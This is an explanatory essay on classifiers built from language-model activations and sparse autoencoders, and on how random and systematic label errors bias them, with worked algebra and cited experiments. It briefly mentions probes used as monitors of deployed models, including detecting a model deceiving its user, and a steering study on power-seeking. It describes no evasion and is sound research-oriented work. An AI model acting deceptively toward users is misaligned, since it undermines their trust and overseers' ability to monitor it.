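# Do classifiers built on a language model's internal features inherit the biases of their labels and the limits of the probe?

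## What a probe is and where human labels enter it

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. It predicts some property of the text, such as whether a comment is toxic, or of the model's own behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving a user. The language model's weights do not change while the probe trains. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) to see what the vectors encoded about grammar and meaning. For years probes were mainly a tool for such research. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) describes them as increasingly common monitors for deployed models, because a linear probe on one layer takes almost no compute to run and a developer can train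 it from tens to hundreds of labelled examples.

Suppose a team that runs an online forum wants to find disrespectful posts. Its members read 200 posts from a few of the forum's boards, label each one "disrespectful" or not, and train a probe on the labeled posts that they would like to use on the whole platform. Two hundred examples is a normal number for this kind of work. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), a study of persuasion in conversations, used roughly 100 per class. Checkervarty's probes for high-stakes situations mostly stopped improving at 110 to 170 training examples. Probes for whether a model had followed its user's instructions needed 350 or more, because that concept covers kinds of conversation that have little in common. If disrespect takes many forms on the forum, 200 posts may be too few.

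### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, called an activation, which typically contains several thousand numbers. A post of 50 tokens therefore has 50 activations at each layer, but the classifier needs a single vector per post. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried four ways to get one: the plain average, a weighted average, the largest value across tokens at each position in the vector, and the last token's activation alone. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mostly use the last token because the rest of the text precedes it.

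Call the resulting vector $x$. A linear probe multiplies each of its values by a weight and adds up the products. One common way to find the weights is logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big]$$

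usually with a penalty on large weights. Here $y_i$ is 1 if the team labelled post $i$ disrespectful and 0 if it did not. The loss is large wherever the probe gives a confident answer that contradicts the label, whether or not the label is right.

The other common method, the difference of class means, needs no optimisation. The team averages the activations of the posts it labelled disrespectful ($\mu^+$), averages the rest ($\mu^-$), and subtracts:

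$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied this formula to activations centred at zero to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They argue that logistic regression can miss the direction that represents truth because it looks for the boundary that best separates the training examples. If a second feature overlaps with truth in the activations, the boundary tilts to avoid the interference, and the weights no longer point along the truth direction. On the larger models Marks and Tegmark tested, the two methods classified statements about equally well.

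Logistic regression gives each number in an activation its own weight, and an activation holds far more numbers than the team has posts. With that many weights, it can usually reproduce whatever labels it trains on, including wrong ones. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of image models, logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts. A perfect score on the training posts is therefore no evidence that the labels were correct.

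### Sparse autoencoders

The numbers in an activation are hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, most of them meant to be interpretable. It has an encoder, which computes the features, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f(x) = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

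In the most widely used open SAEs the function $\phi$ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero features, so the network scores better when it uses fewer of them.

Neither term refers to toxicity, respect or any other concept, so researchers call the method unsupervised. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. Its successor for Gemma 3, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), offers SAEs with about 16,000 to one million features and targets of 10 to 150 active features at a time.

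An SAE probe is a linear probe whose inputs are selected SAE features instead of raw activation values.

### Training on the 200 posts

Suppose the team uses 120 posts for training, 40 for validation and 40 for testing, with equal numbers of disrespectful and acceptable posts in each part. It runs all 200 through the language model and stores the activations. For an SAE probe, it also passes the activations through an SAE that someone else trained. The labels play no part in either computation.

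They come in when the team chooses features. Kantamneni and colleagues work out, for each feature $i$, the gap $d_i$ between its average values in the two classes, and keep the $k$ features with the largest gaps:

$$d_i = \big|\, m_i^+ - m_i^- \,\big|$$

Here $m_i^+$ is the average value of feature $i$ over the training posts labeled "disrespectful", and $m_i^-$ is its average over the rest. They set $k$ to 16 for probes that a person can easily inspect and to 128 for better performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who kept 1,024 features, point out that features differ in scale, so this rule can rank a feature with large values above one with small values that separates the classes better. The SAE learned its features without labels, but the labels determine which ones the probe uses. If the team marked friendly swearing as disrespectful, a feature for swear words will rank higher than it should.

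Next the team fits the weights, using one of the two formulas for linear probes. Some classifiers skip this step but still use labels to choose their features. One is the toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for the Qwen3 models. For each language, its developers measured how often each feature was active in 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, then kept the few features with the largest gap between the two groups. They also use the same labels in a shortcut for picking a layer, which is to take the one whose best feature shows the largest gap. The resulting rule classifies a text as toxic if any of the chosen features is active on any token. In English it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.90, and a tenth of the labelled data preserved about 99% of the performance averaged over 13 languages.

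The formulas leave several settings open, including the layer, the number of features, the strength of the penalty on large weights, and the score above which the platform flags a post. Developers usually train a probe for each candidate setting and keep the one that agrees best with the labels on the validation posts. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values of the penalty for each logistic regression probe, and found that layer 20 of the model Gemma-2-9B worked best for probes on raw activations. When they corrupted labels on purpose in a later experiment, they stopped choosing between methods by validation score, because the validation labels were corrupted too. Labels can still affect the settings when developers hold out no validation data. Tyagi and Heimersheim held none out for their main results, since they wanted to imitate a developer with only a handful of positive examples.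 But for Gemma-2-9B they took layer 20 from Kantamneni and colleagues, who had chosen it using labelled datasets.

Finally, the team scores the probe on the 40 test posts. The same people labelled the training and test posts, so any labelling habit they have affects both sets, and a probe that has learned the habit scores higher for it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on companies that sell both training data and evaluations of language models, treats this overlap of annotators as a source of bias even when the companies act in good faith and leak no test questions.

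### What the test score measures

Most work on probes reports the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means the probe's ranking agrees perfectly with the team's labels. The team's test set has 20 posts labeled disrespectful and 20 labeled acceptable, which makes 400 pairs with one post from each group. An AUROC of 0.90 means the probe orders 360 of those pairs as the labels do.

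AUROC needs no threshold, and its meaning does not depend on how common the positive class is, as *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out. That makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can mislead a platform about how many flags will be correct. Suppose 1% of 100,000 daily posts are disrespectful, and the team picks a threshold at which the probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A probe with an AUROC above 0.9 may well perform like this. It will flag 900 disrespectful posts and 9,900 acceptable ones, so about one flag in twelve will be correct.

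### Why freezing the model does not remove the labels

A classifier built on a language model is not free of the labellers' opinions, even though their labels never changed the model. Belinkov's formal definition separates the original model, which only supplies representations once its own training is over, from the probing classifier, which researchers train and evaluate on a second, annotated dataset. So although the language model is frozen, the probe learns its working definition of "disrespectful" from the team's 200 labels.

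Developers can use fewer human labels, but they then rely on human judgement elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark also tested contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method that takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and finds a direction that places the statements in each pair far apart. Somebody has to supply the pairs, and it isn't obvious what the disrespectful counterpart of a forum post would be. Checkervarty had language models write the training conversations from a definition of the concept and a hand-written example. Language models also supplied or confirmed the labels on the evaluation data, and people checked 30 to 40% of the samples by hand for two of the three concepts. The judgement about what counts as the concept then comes from the definition, the example, and the models' interpretation of both.

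A team could also pick SAE features by their descriptions, which another language model usually writes from the texts that activate each feature most. The descriptions are not always reliable. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Copied errors and new text

A probe may copy the errors in its labels. Separately, it may be less accurate on text unlike the posts it was trained on.

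The team needs a better standard to compare its labels with before it can call any of them errors. Suppose its members tend to mark blunt posts from one regional board as disrespectful, but most of the regulars there, who know the local manner, disagree. If the regulars' view is the reference, the probe has inherited the bias if it also flags new blunt posts that the regulars find acceptable, and a probe trained on corrected labels flags fewer of them. The retraining is needed because the activations might lead the probe to make the same mistake whatever the labels were.

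Posts where the team's label differs from the reference label need separate scoring, because an average over all posts can hide the probe's results on them. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a check of this kind on CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, used the majority answer as the reference, and scored their probes separately on the sentences where it differed from the original label. A probe that gives the reference answer on these sentences has not copied those label errors, even though its training labels contained similar ones.

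Accuracy on new text means accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) text, which differs from the probe's training set in source, topic, style, language or length. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained on email spam and tested on SMS spam. Kantamneni and colleagues translated some of their test prompts into other languages, and in another test replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. For the forum, OOD text would include posts from boards the team never sampled, posts in other languages and posts that use next year's slang.

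A lower score on such text may mean only that the text is harder to classify, not that the training posts were too narrow. To tell which, the team can compare its probe with one of the same kind trained on labelled examples of the new text. Checkervarty calls that second probe's score the ceiling. It was about 0.98 AUROC for all three concepts in the study, so a shortfall there came from the training data. If the team's probe scores well below the ceiling on the rest of the platform, it has inherited the limits of its 200 posts. If the ceiling itself is low, more varied posts will not help much, because the problem is the choice of layer, the probe's linear form, or labels too inconsistent for any classifier to predict.

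Either failure can occur without the other. For example, a probe might reproduce the team's bias on every board of the forum, and it would still appear accurate as long as the team labelled the posts used to test it. The 40 test posts do little to reveal either problem because they come from the same few boards as the training posts and were labelled by the same people.

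## What wrong labels do to a linear classifier in theory

A tired team member who sometimes presses the wrong key adds random label noise, meaning errors that do not depend on the text beyond its true class. A team member who reads a regional dialect as rude adds systematic label bias, meaning errors that depend on some other property of the text. Random errors can do little damage, while the same number of systematic errors can change what the probe detects. The correct label is again the one each board's regulars would give.

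### Random flips shorten the vector

Suppose half of the training posts are truly disrespectful, and each label flips with probability $r$ whatever the post contains. Write $\mu_1$ for the average activation of the truly disrespectful posts and $\mu_0$ for that of the truly acceptable ones. The posts labelled disrespectful are now a mixture: a share $1-r$ of them deserve the label and a share $r$ do not. The other group is mixed in the same proportions, so the two averages are

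$$\mu^+ = (1-r)\mu_1 + r\mu_0, \qquad \mu^- = r\mu_1 + (1-r)\mu_0$$

and the difference-of-means probe becomes

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^- = (1-2r)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The vector keeps 80% of its length when 10% of labels are flipped, and 40% when 30% are flipped. Its direction stays the same in both cases, so the ranking of posts and the AUROC on correctly labelled posts don't change. But the probabilities move towards 0.5, so a platform that removes every post with a probability above 0.9 will remove fewer.

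The two kinds of error can occur at different rates. If a share $\alpha$ of the posts labelled disrespectful are really acceptable, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled acceptable are really disrespectful, the same subtraction gives $(1-\alpha-\beta)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. This difference points in the same direction as $\mu_1-\mu_0$ as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1.

Wrong labels do more harm to a classifier's threshold than to its ranking of examples. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) studied linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that adjusts the difference of means for the spread of the data and sets its own threshold. Random flips leave its decision boundary parallel to the correct one but almost always shift it, unless the two classes are equally common. One of their examples has nine common cases for every rare one, class means two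 standard deviations apart, and 30% of labels flipped. Their formula implies that even with unlimited data the classifier catches about 15% of the rare class, while the best possible classifier catches 46%. This loss is easy to miss in the overall error rate, which rises only from 7.0% to about 8.6%. A team that trains on a rare concept with noisy labels can therefore trust the ranking more than the threshold, and should reset the threshold using posts with reliable labels.

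### Systematic bias turns the vector

Now let some posts be in a dialect. Write $y=1$ for a disrespectful post and $d=1$ for a dialect post, and suppose that each property adds a fixed vector to the activation:

$$x = y\Delta + d\Gamma + \text{noise}$$

Here $\Delta$ is what disrespect adds and $\Gamma$ is what dialect adds. The two properties are independent and each is present half the time, so the four kinds of post are equally common. The annotators label everything correctly, with one exception: they mark a harmless dialect post as disrespectful with probability $b$. (This $b$ is a probability, not the offset of a logistic regression.)

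Out of every four posts, $2+b$ on average end up with the label "disrespectful". Two of those are truly disrespectful, and $1+b$ are in dialect. The other $2-b$ posts end up with the label "acceptable". None of those is disrespectful, and $1-b$ are in dialect. The weight on $\Delta$ is the gap between the two groups in their share of disrespectful posts, and the weight on $\Gamma$ is the gap in their share of dialect posts:

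$$\frac{2}{2+b} - 0 = \frac{2}{2+b}, \qquad \frac{1+b}{2+b} - \frac{1-b}{2-b} = \frac{2b}{4-b^2}$$

The noise averages out, which leaves

$$\theta = \frac{2}{2+b}\,\Delta + \frac{2b}{4-b^2}\,\Gamma.$$

For $b = 0.3$, the weights on $\Delta$ and $\Gamma$ are $2/2.3 = 0.870$ and $0.6/3.91 = 0.153$. Harmless dialect posts make up a quarter of the total, so only 7.5% of the labels are wrong. If the team had made the same number of errors at random, the vector would have been $0.85\,\Delta$, with no $\Gamma$ component.

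A weight of 0.153 looks small, but its effect on the score also depends on how long $\Gamma$ is. If $\Delta$ and $\Gamma$ are orthogonal, disrespect raises a post's score by $0.870\,\|\Delta\|^2$ and dialect raises it by $0.153\,\|\Gamma\|^2$. The length counts twice because $\Gamma$ is present both in the probe's vector and in the post's activation. For any $b$, the ratio of the two effects is

$$\frac{b}{2-b}\cdot\frac{\|\Gamma\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

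When the two vectors are equally long and $b$ is 0.3, dialect moves the score 18% as much as disrespect does. When $\Gamma$ is twice as long, dialect moves it 71% as much. The dialect vector could easily be the longer one, since dialect affects most words in a post and disrespect may affect only a few.

If the noise has a standard deviation of half the length of $\Delta$ in every direction, and the threshold is midway between the average scores of the two labelled groups, a probe trained on correct labels wrongly flags 16% of harmless posts, whether or not they are in dialect. With the biased labels and $\Gamma$ twice as long as $\Delta$, the probe flags 44% of harmless dialect posts and 7% of other harmless posts. In this example, it wrongly flags dialect posts more often than the annotators did, since they wrongly marked 30% of the harmless ones. It also catches only 66% of disrespectful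 posts in the standard language, compared with 84% when the labels are correct.

The same algebra applies to the gaps between class averages that determine which features an SAE probe uses. Random flips shrink every gap by the same factor, so with enough posts the features keep the same ranking. Under the dialect bias, a feature that responds only to disrespect keeps 87% of its gap. A feature that responds only to dialect should have no gap, but it gets one equal to 15% of its usual change in value. Once the dialect feature's values are about six times as large as the disrespect feature's, it ranks first.

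If $\Delta$ and $\Gamma$ are not orthogonal, a probe trained on perfect labels also responds to dialect, by $\Delta^\top\Gamma$. That part of the error comes from the language model's activations, and relabelling the training posts would not remove it.

### Whitening reduces the effect

Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

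$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\theta$$

This is equivalent to first whitening the activations, or rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. A long vector such as $\Gamma$ then no longer has more influence because of its length. The covariance of all the activations taken together does not depend on the labels, so wrong labels affect $w$ only through $\theta$. Random flips therefore shorten $w$ too, without changing its direction. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) points this out for the closely related method of least squares.

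In the dialect example, set the length of $\Delta$ to 1, the length of $\Gamma$ to 2 and the noise to 0.5. A property that is present half the time contributes a quarter of its squared length to the variance. The variance is therefore $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ along $\Delta$ and $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$ along $\Gamma$. Dividing by these changes the ratio of the two effects from 71% to

$$0.706 \times \frac{0.5}{1.25} = 0.28.$$

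So dialect still moves the score by 28% as much as disrespect. Less noise would lower this, but only to 18%, the figure for two vectors of equal length. With a lot of noise, whitening changes almost nothing. If $\Gamma$ is the shorter vector, whitening makes the bias worse, because it stretches the dialect direction. No rescaling of the inputs can undo the correlation between the labels and dialect.

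### Testing against wrong labels

When the errors in the test labels are random, there is an exact formula for what they do to the AUROC. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again the shares of wrong labels within each labelled group. Their proof goes through the balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes, but counting pairs gives the same result. Draw one post labelled disrespectful and one labelled acceptable. With probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ both labels are right, and the probe orders the pair as labelled with its clean AUROC, $A$. With probability $\alpha\beta$ both are wrong, and the chance is $1-A$. Otherwise the two posts belong to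 the same true class, and the chance is one half. Adding up the three cases gives the formula.

Take a probe with a clean AUROC of 0.95 and 10% contamination on each side:

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.86$$

A probe with a clean AUROC of 0.90 would get 0.82 on the noisy labels, and a perfect one would get 0.90. The noise lowers every probe's score and narrows the gaps between probes, but the better probe still scores higher. The narrower gaps may be hard to detect with a small test set. Noise can change which probe scores higher on overall accuracy or F1. Menon and colleagues give evidence that AUROC and balanced error are essentially the only common measures that a developer can optimise on noisy labels without knowing the noise rates.

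When one class is rare, contamination can differ greatly from the flip rate. Suppose 1% of posts are disrespectful and annotators flip 5% of labels in both classes. Most of the posts they label disrespectful are actually acceptable, so $\alpha$ is 0.84 and $\beta$ is close to zero. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on correct labels would then score about 0.57 on the annotators' labels. A poor score on a random sample of platform posts may therefore be due more to label errors than to the probe.

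The formula requires that the wrongly labelled posts look like the rest of their true class. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) states this condition explicitly: the two labelled groups can contain different mixes of positives and negatives, but the positives have the same distribution in both groups, and so do the negatives. Dialect bias breaks the condition, because every acceptable post labelled "disrespectful" is in dialect. This has the following consequences for the dialect example, again with $\Gamma$ twice as long as $\Delta$.

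| Probe | Effect of dialect relative to disrespect | AUROC, correct test labels | AUROC, biased test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, correct training labels | 0% | 0.921 | 0.866 |
| Difference of means, biased training labels | 71% | 0.865 | 0.855 |
| Whitened, biased training labels | 28% | 0.911 | 0.874 |

The whitened probe scores highest on biased test labels, although it is worse than the probe with no dialect bias. A team that chose the highest-scoring probe would therefore choose one that penalises dialect. With $\alpha = 0.13$ and $\beta = 0$, the formula correctly predicts 0.866 for the unbiased probe, whose scores ignore dialect. It predicts 0.817 and 0.858 for the two biased probes, but they score higher than that because they make the same mistakes as the test labels.

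Label errors that depend on the text do not always change how probes rank. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) analysed annotators who make most of their errors on borderline cases and few on clear ones. Under certain conditions on how the error rates differ between the classes, the noisy labels still put the posts in the right order of likelihood, and a developer who maximises AUROC on enough noisy labels also maximises it on clean ones. This seems a fair description of errors on posts that are hard to judge, but it does not fit the dialect case, where annotators mislabel posts that are clearly harmless to anyone who knows the dialect.

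### A better algorithm cannot recover the missing information

The difference of means is a crude method, and one might hope that a cleverer one would see through the bias. Consider what the best possible classifier would learn from the biased labels. Suppose a certain kind of dialect post is disrespectful 40% of the time, so that the right decision is to leave it up. The annotators mark all of the disrespectful ones and 30% of the rest:

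$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

Most posts of this kind now carry the label "disrespectful", so the best classifier for these labels will flag them. In general, it flags a dialect post once the post's chance of actually being disrespectful passes 29%, while the cut-off for other posts remains 50%. If $b$ rises above one half, the classifier flags every dialect post.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turned this into a general limit. They define the relative signal strength of an example, which for two classes is

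$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-\tfrac12}{\eta(x)-\tfrac12},\ 0\right\}$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the chance that the true label is positive and $\tilde\eta(x)$ is the chance that the noisy label is. It is zero wherever the noisy majority label differs from the correct one, as it is for the post above. Suppose all that a developer knows is that the signal is adequate on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples. Then no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below $\varepsilon/2$ for two classes, however many examples it has. If that share is 10% of the forum's posts, the guaranteed excess cannot be lower than five percentage points.

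Zhu and colleagues also proved that training as if the labels were correct comes close to this limit. They tested the idea with a setup much like a probe, a linear classifier on the frozen features of an image model, and got the best results to date on a benchmark of human labelling errors. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, had similarly concluded that noisy labels are not enough without some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. So a team that suspects systematic bias would do better to get a second opinion on some of the labels than to use a noise-correcting algorithm.

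### Logistic regression and random noise

The guarantee for random flips covers the difference of means but not logistic regression. *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) studies a family of convex losses that includes the logistic loss. It proves that for any loss in the family and any rate of random noise above zero, there is a small dataset that a linear classifier learns perfectly from clean labels but classifies no better than a coin toss after training on noisy ones.

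The dataset has two dimensions and three distinct points, all with positive true labels. A quarter of the examples lie at $(1, 0)$, a quarter at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$ and half at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is small. With clean labels, a large first weight gives every point a positive score. After random flips, some copies of $(1, 0)$ have a negative label, and a confident positive score on those copies adds a large loss. With 10% of labels flipped, the logistic loss at that point is lowest when the score is about 2.2, which limits the first weight. Raising the second weight then lowers the total loss, because it improves the score at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$ five times as fast as it harms the score at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$. Once the second weight is larger than the first, the classifier gets half of the examples wrong. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the sum of the absolute weights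 helps.

Van Rooyen and colleagues replied with a convex loss outside the family. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and $v$ is the classifier's score, their "unhinged" loss is

$$\ell(y, v) = 1 - yv.$$

The unhinged loss keeps falling as a correct score grows, instead of levelling off at zero, so large gains on correct labels can balance large losses on flipped ones. If the length of the weight vector is limited, the best solution is the average of $yx$, which for balanced classes points along the difference between the class means. Up to scale and a constant, it is the only convex loss with a strong form of robustness to random flips. On a version of the three-point dataset, a classifier trained with it made no errors with up to 40% of labels flipped, while a support vector machine's hinge loss gave average error rates of 15% with 10% of labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped.

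They also found that with a strong penalty on the squared length of the weights, the solution for any smooth loss in the family approaches the difference of means. This happens because the penalty keeps all scores near zero, where the loss is close to a straight line. The penalty a team tunes for its logistic regression therefore also determines how much random label errors can change the vector's direction.

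The difference of means is still not the better probe in general. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, answered with another three-point dataset, on which the unhinged loss gives 50% errors even when every label is correct. Robustness in this sense means only that label noise makes the classifier no worse than it would be with correct labels. Long and Servedio add that the method has done reasonably well on natural data.

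The 2010 example is also somewhat artificial. It works only for a classifier without an offset, since a classifier with one could call everything positive. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the restriction to linear classifiers, not to the loss. A linear probe has that restriction, and a more flexible classifier would need more labelled posts. Still, these are worst cases, and a developer has no particular reason to expect activations to resemble them.

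### More dimensions than posts

The formulas so far assume unlimited data, but the forum team has 120 training posts and several thousand numbers per activation. Randomly flipped labels shorten the part of the difference of means that carries the concept, but they don't reduce the sampling error in the other directions.

Suppose an activation has 4,000 values with independent noise of equal standard deviation, and the length of $\Delta$ is four times that standard deviation. With unlimited data, a difference-of-means probe would have an AUROC above 0.99 at any flip rate below one half. With 60 posts per class, its expected AUROC is about 0.82 if the labels are correct, 0.77 if 10% are flipped and 0.65 if 30% are. The probe's direction is still right on average, but the estimate from any one sample is noisy. More posts would reduce that noise but not the dialect bias, because the weight on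 $\Gamma$ does not shrink as the sample grows.

For logistic regression, the number of spare dimensions also determines how much fitting the wrong labels hurts accuracy on new posts. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, studied the classifier that logistic regression approaches when it trains without a penalty until it fits every training label. With enough dimensions per example, this classifier can be nearly optimal even if an adversary chooses a limited share of the labels to flip. Roughly, it can memorise each wrong label in directions that hardly affect its predictions on other examples.

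The outcome is worse when there are only somewhat more dimensions than examples. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) proves that a classifier fitting all the noisy labels can then have excess error that does not shrink to zero as the dataset grows, and that stopping training early can do better. In the paper's experiments, a linear classifier trained with 40% label noise behaved this way.

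It is hard to say which result describes the forum's probe. Each activation has several thousand values, far more than the 120 posts, but many of those values vary together, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller. An SAE probe with 16 features is less vulnerable to wrong labels because it has fewer weights than posts and cannot memorise every flipped label. It is only partly protected, because the 16 features were chosen from many thousands using the same noisy labels.

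### Real activations

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested some of this geometry on actual language models. They computed differences of means for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, from 800 pairs of responses with and without the behaviour. They used the vectors for steering, which means adding them to a model's activations to change its behaviour, but a probe would use the same vectors. When they swapped the labels in some of the pairs, the vector became shorter and barely turned, as the formula for random flips predicts. When they replaced some of the pairs with examples of a different behaviour, the vector turned towards that behaviour. The dialect derivation would suggest such a turn, although this test is not quite the same as annotator bias because it changed the examples as well as the labels.

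Anderson and colleagues also tried to repair the vectors with robust estimates of the mean, which give less weight to outlying examples. Most of these had almost no effect. They attribute this to activations that do not follow a normal distribution, a problem made worse by having more dimensions than examples. One estimator worked well in most cases, but when the two behaviours had similar vectors, it could discard the good examples and keep the bad ones. Such methods may not catch posts that annotators mislabel because of dialect, since these are ordinary posts and may not be outliers.

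Other assumptions of the dialect model are harder to check. It treats disrespect as a single vector that is the same in every post, although sarcasm and open insults may well affect the activations differently. It also assumes that dialect is equally common among disrespectful and acceptable posts. If 70% of the disrespectful posts in the sample were in dialect and only 30% of the acceptable ones, even perfect labels would give the vector $\Delta + 0.4\,\Gamma$, which puts more than twice as much weight on dialect as the biased annotators' labels did.

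The lengths of $\Delta$ and $\Gamma$ matter most, and they have to be measured on a particular model and layer because the theory does not supply them. With $b = 0.3$ and orthogonal vectors, dialect has 4% of the effect of disrespect if $\Gamma$ is half as long as $\Delta$, and 159% if $\Gamma$ is three times as long.

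## Experiments that corrupt or repair the training labels

The algebra predicts that label errors tied to some property of the text do more damage than the same number of random errors. Researchers can test this by changing the labels while keeping the texts, model and training recipe the same. In most of these experiments structured errors do more damage, in one case twice as much. But the clearest comparisons come from classifiers made by retraining a whole language model, and the difference nearly disappeared in the experiment with the most realistic annotator errors.

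### Annotators' errors and random flips

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers that three language models gave to questions about supplied documents. It counts an answer as a hallucination if the document contradicts it or does not support it, and 35% of the answers were hallucinations. Up to six annotators judged each answer, and the majority decided its label. The task is hard, partly because some of the documents are very long. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time.

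Besides these final labels, Chen and colleagues made four faulty sets for training:

- **Weak supervision.** A commercial language model judged every answer. It agreed with the final human labels 74.9% of the time, so about a quarter of its labels are wrong.
- **Dissenting worker.** They picked an annotator at random and restored all of that person's labels that differed from the final ones. They added more annotators until 15% of the labels were wrong.
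- **Dissenting label.** They restored individual dissenting labels at random, whoever had given them, again up to 15%.
- **Random flips.** They reversed 15% of the labels without regard to the text or the annotators.

Three detectors learned from these labels, and none was a probe. One was a version of the language model Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by changing some of its weights. The other two prompted a language model to act as judge. The few-shot detector added three labelled examples to the prompt, and the prompt-optimised detector ran that longer prompt through an automatic rewriting tool. Chen and colleagues also tried ReDeEP, a method based on a model's attention, but it learns without labels, so they left it out of this test.

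All the scores below use the correct test labels.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Fine-tuned, F1 | Fine-tuned, accuracy | Few-shot, F1 | Prompt-optimised, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0.663 | 0.727 | 0.692 | 0.670 |
| Weak supervision | 25% | 0.643 | 0.701 | n/a | n/a |
| Dissenting worker | 15% | 0.638 | 0.698 | 0.692 | 0.675 |
| Dissenting label | 15% | 0.632 | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.675 |
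| Random flips | 15% | 0.631 | 0.732 | 0.687 | 0.656 |

The prompted detectors hardly changed, since they use only a few labels. The fine-tuned detector lost 0.020 to 0.032 of F1, and random flips lowered its F1 as much as any other kind of error. Its accuracy, however, fell by 2.6 to 4.3 points with the three realistic kinds of error and did not fall with random flips. Chen and colleagues write in their list of contributions that errors which depend on the text hinder detection significantly, but when they discuss these results they report no significant difference between such errors and random ones. The second statement fits the numbers better, because even a test set of 1,000 answers would leave a standard error of 1.4 points on each accuracy.

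The design may also hide some of the difference, because Chen and colleagues set the fine-tuned detector's threshold to whatever gave the best F1 on the test set. In theory, random flips harm a detector mainly by misplacing its threshold, which this step corrects. They also report accuracy at this threshold, although they chose it to maximize F1.

The dissenting labels are probably a milder kind of structured error than the dialect bias. Annotators disagree most on answers that are hard to judge, and Menon and colleagues showed that errors on borderline cases can leave the ranking intact. The dissenting-worker set comes closer to the forum team's problem because it preserves a worker's habits, but reaching 15% requires combining several workers, whose habits may partly cancel out.

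Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect when they put the faulty labels in the test set. The few-shot detector's F1 rose from 0.692 on the correct test labels to 0.929 on the weak-supervision labels. The detector uses the prompt that produced those labels, with three examples added, so it makes many of the same mistakes. Randomly flipping test labels lowered its F1 to 0.613. A team that uses a language model to label both its training and test posts could get a similarly inflated score.

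### The same error rate with different structure

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model wrote the 2,818 training messages and their labels. Trained on these labels without changes, Laya answered 86.9% of 1,065 test items correctly.

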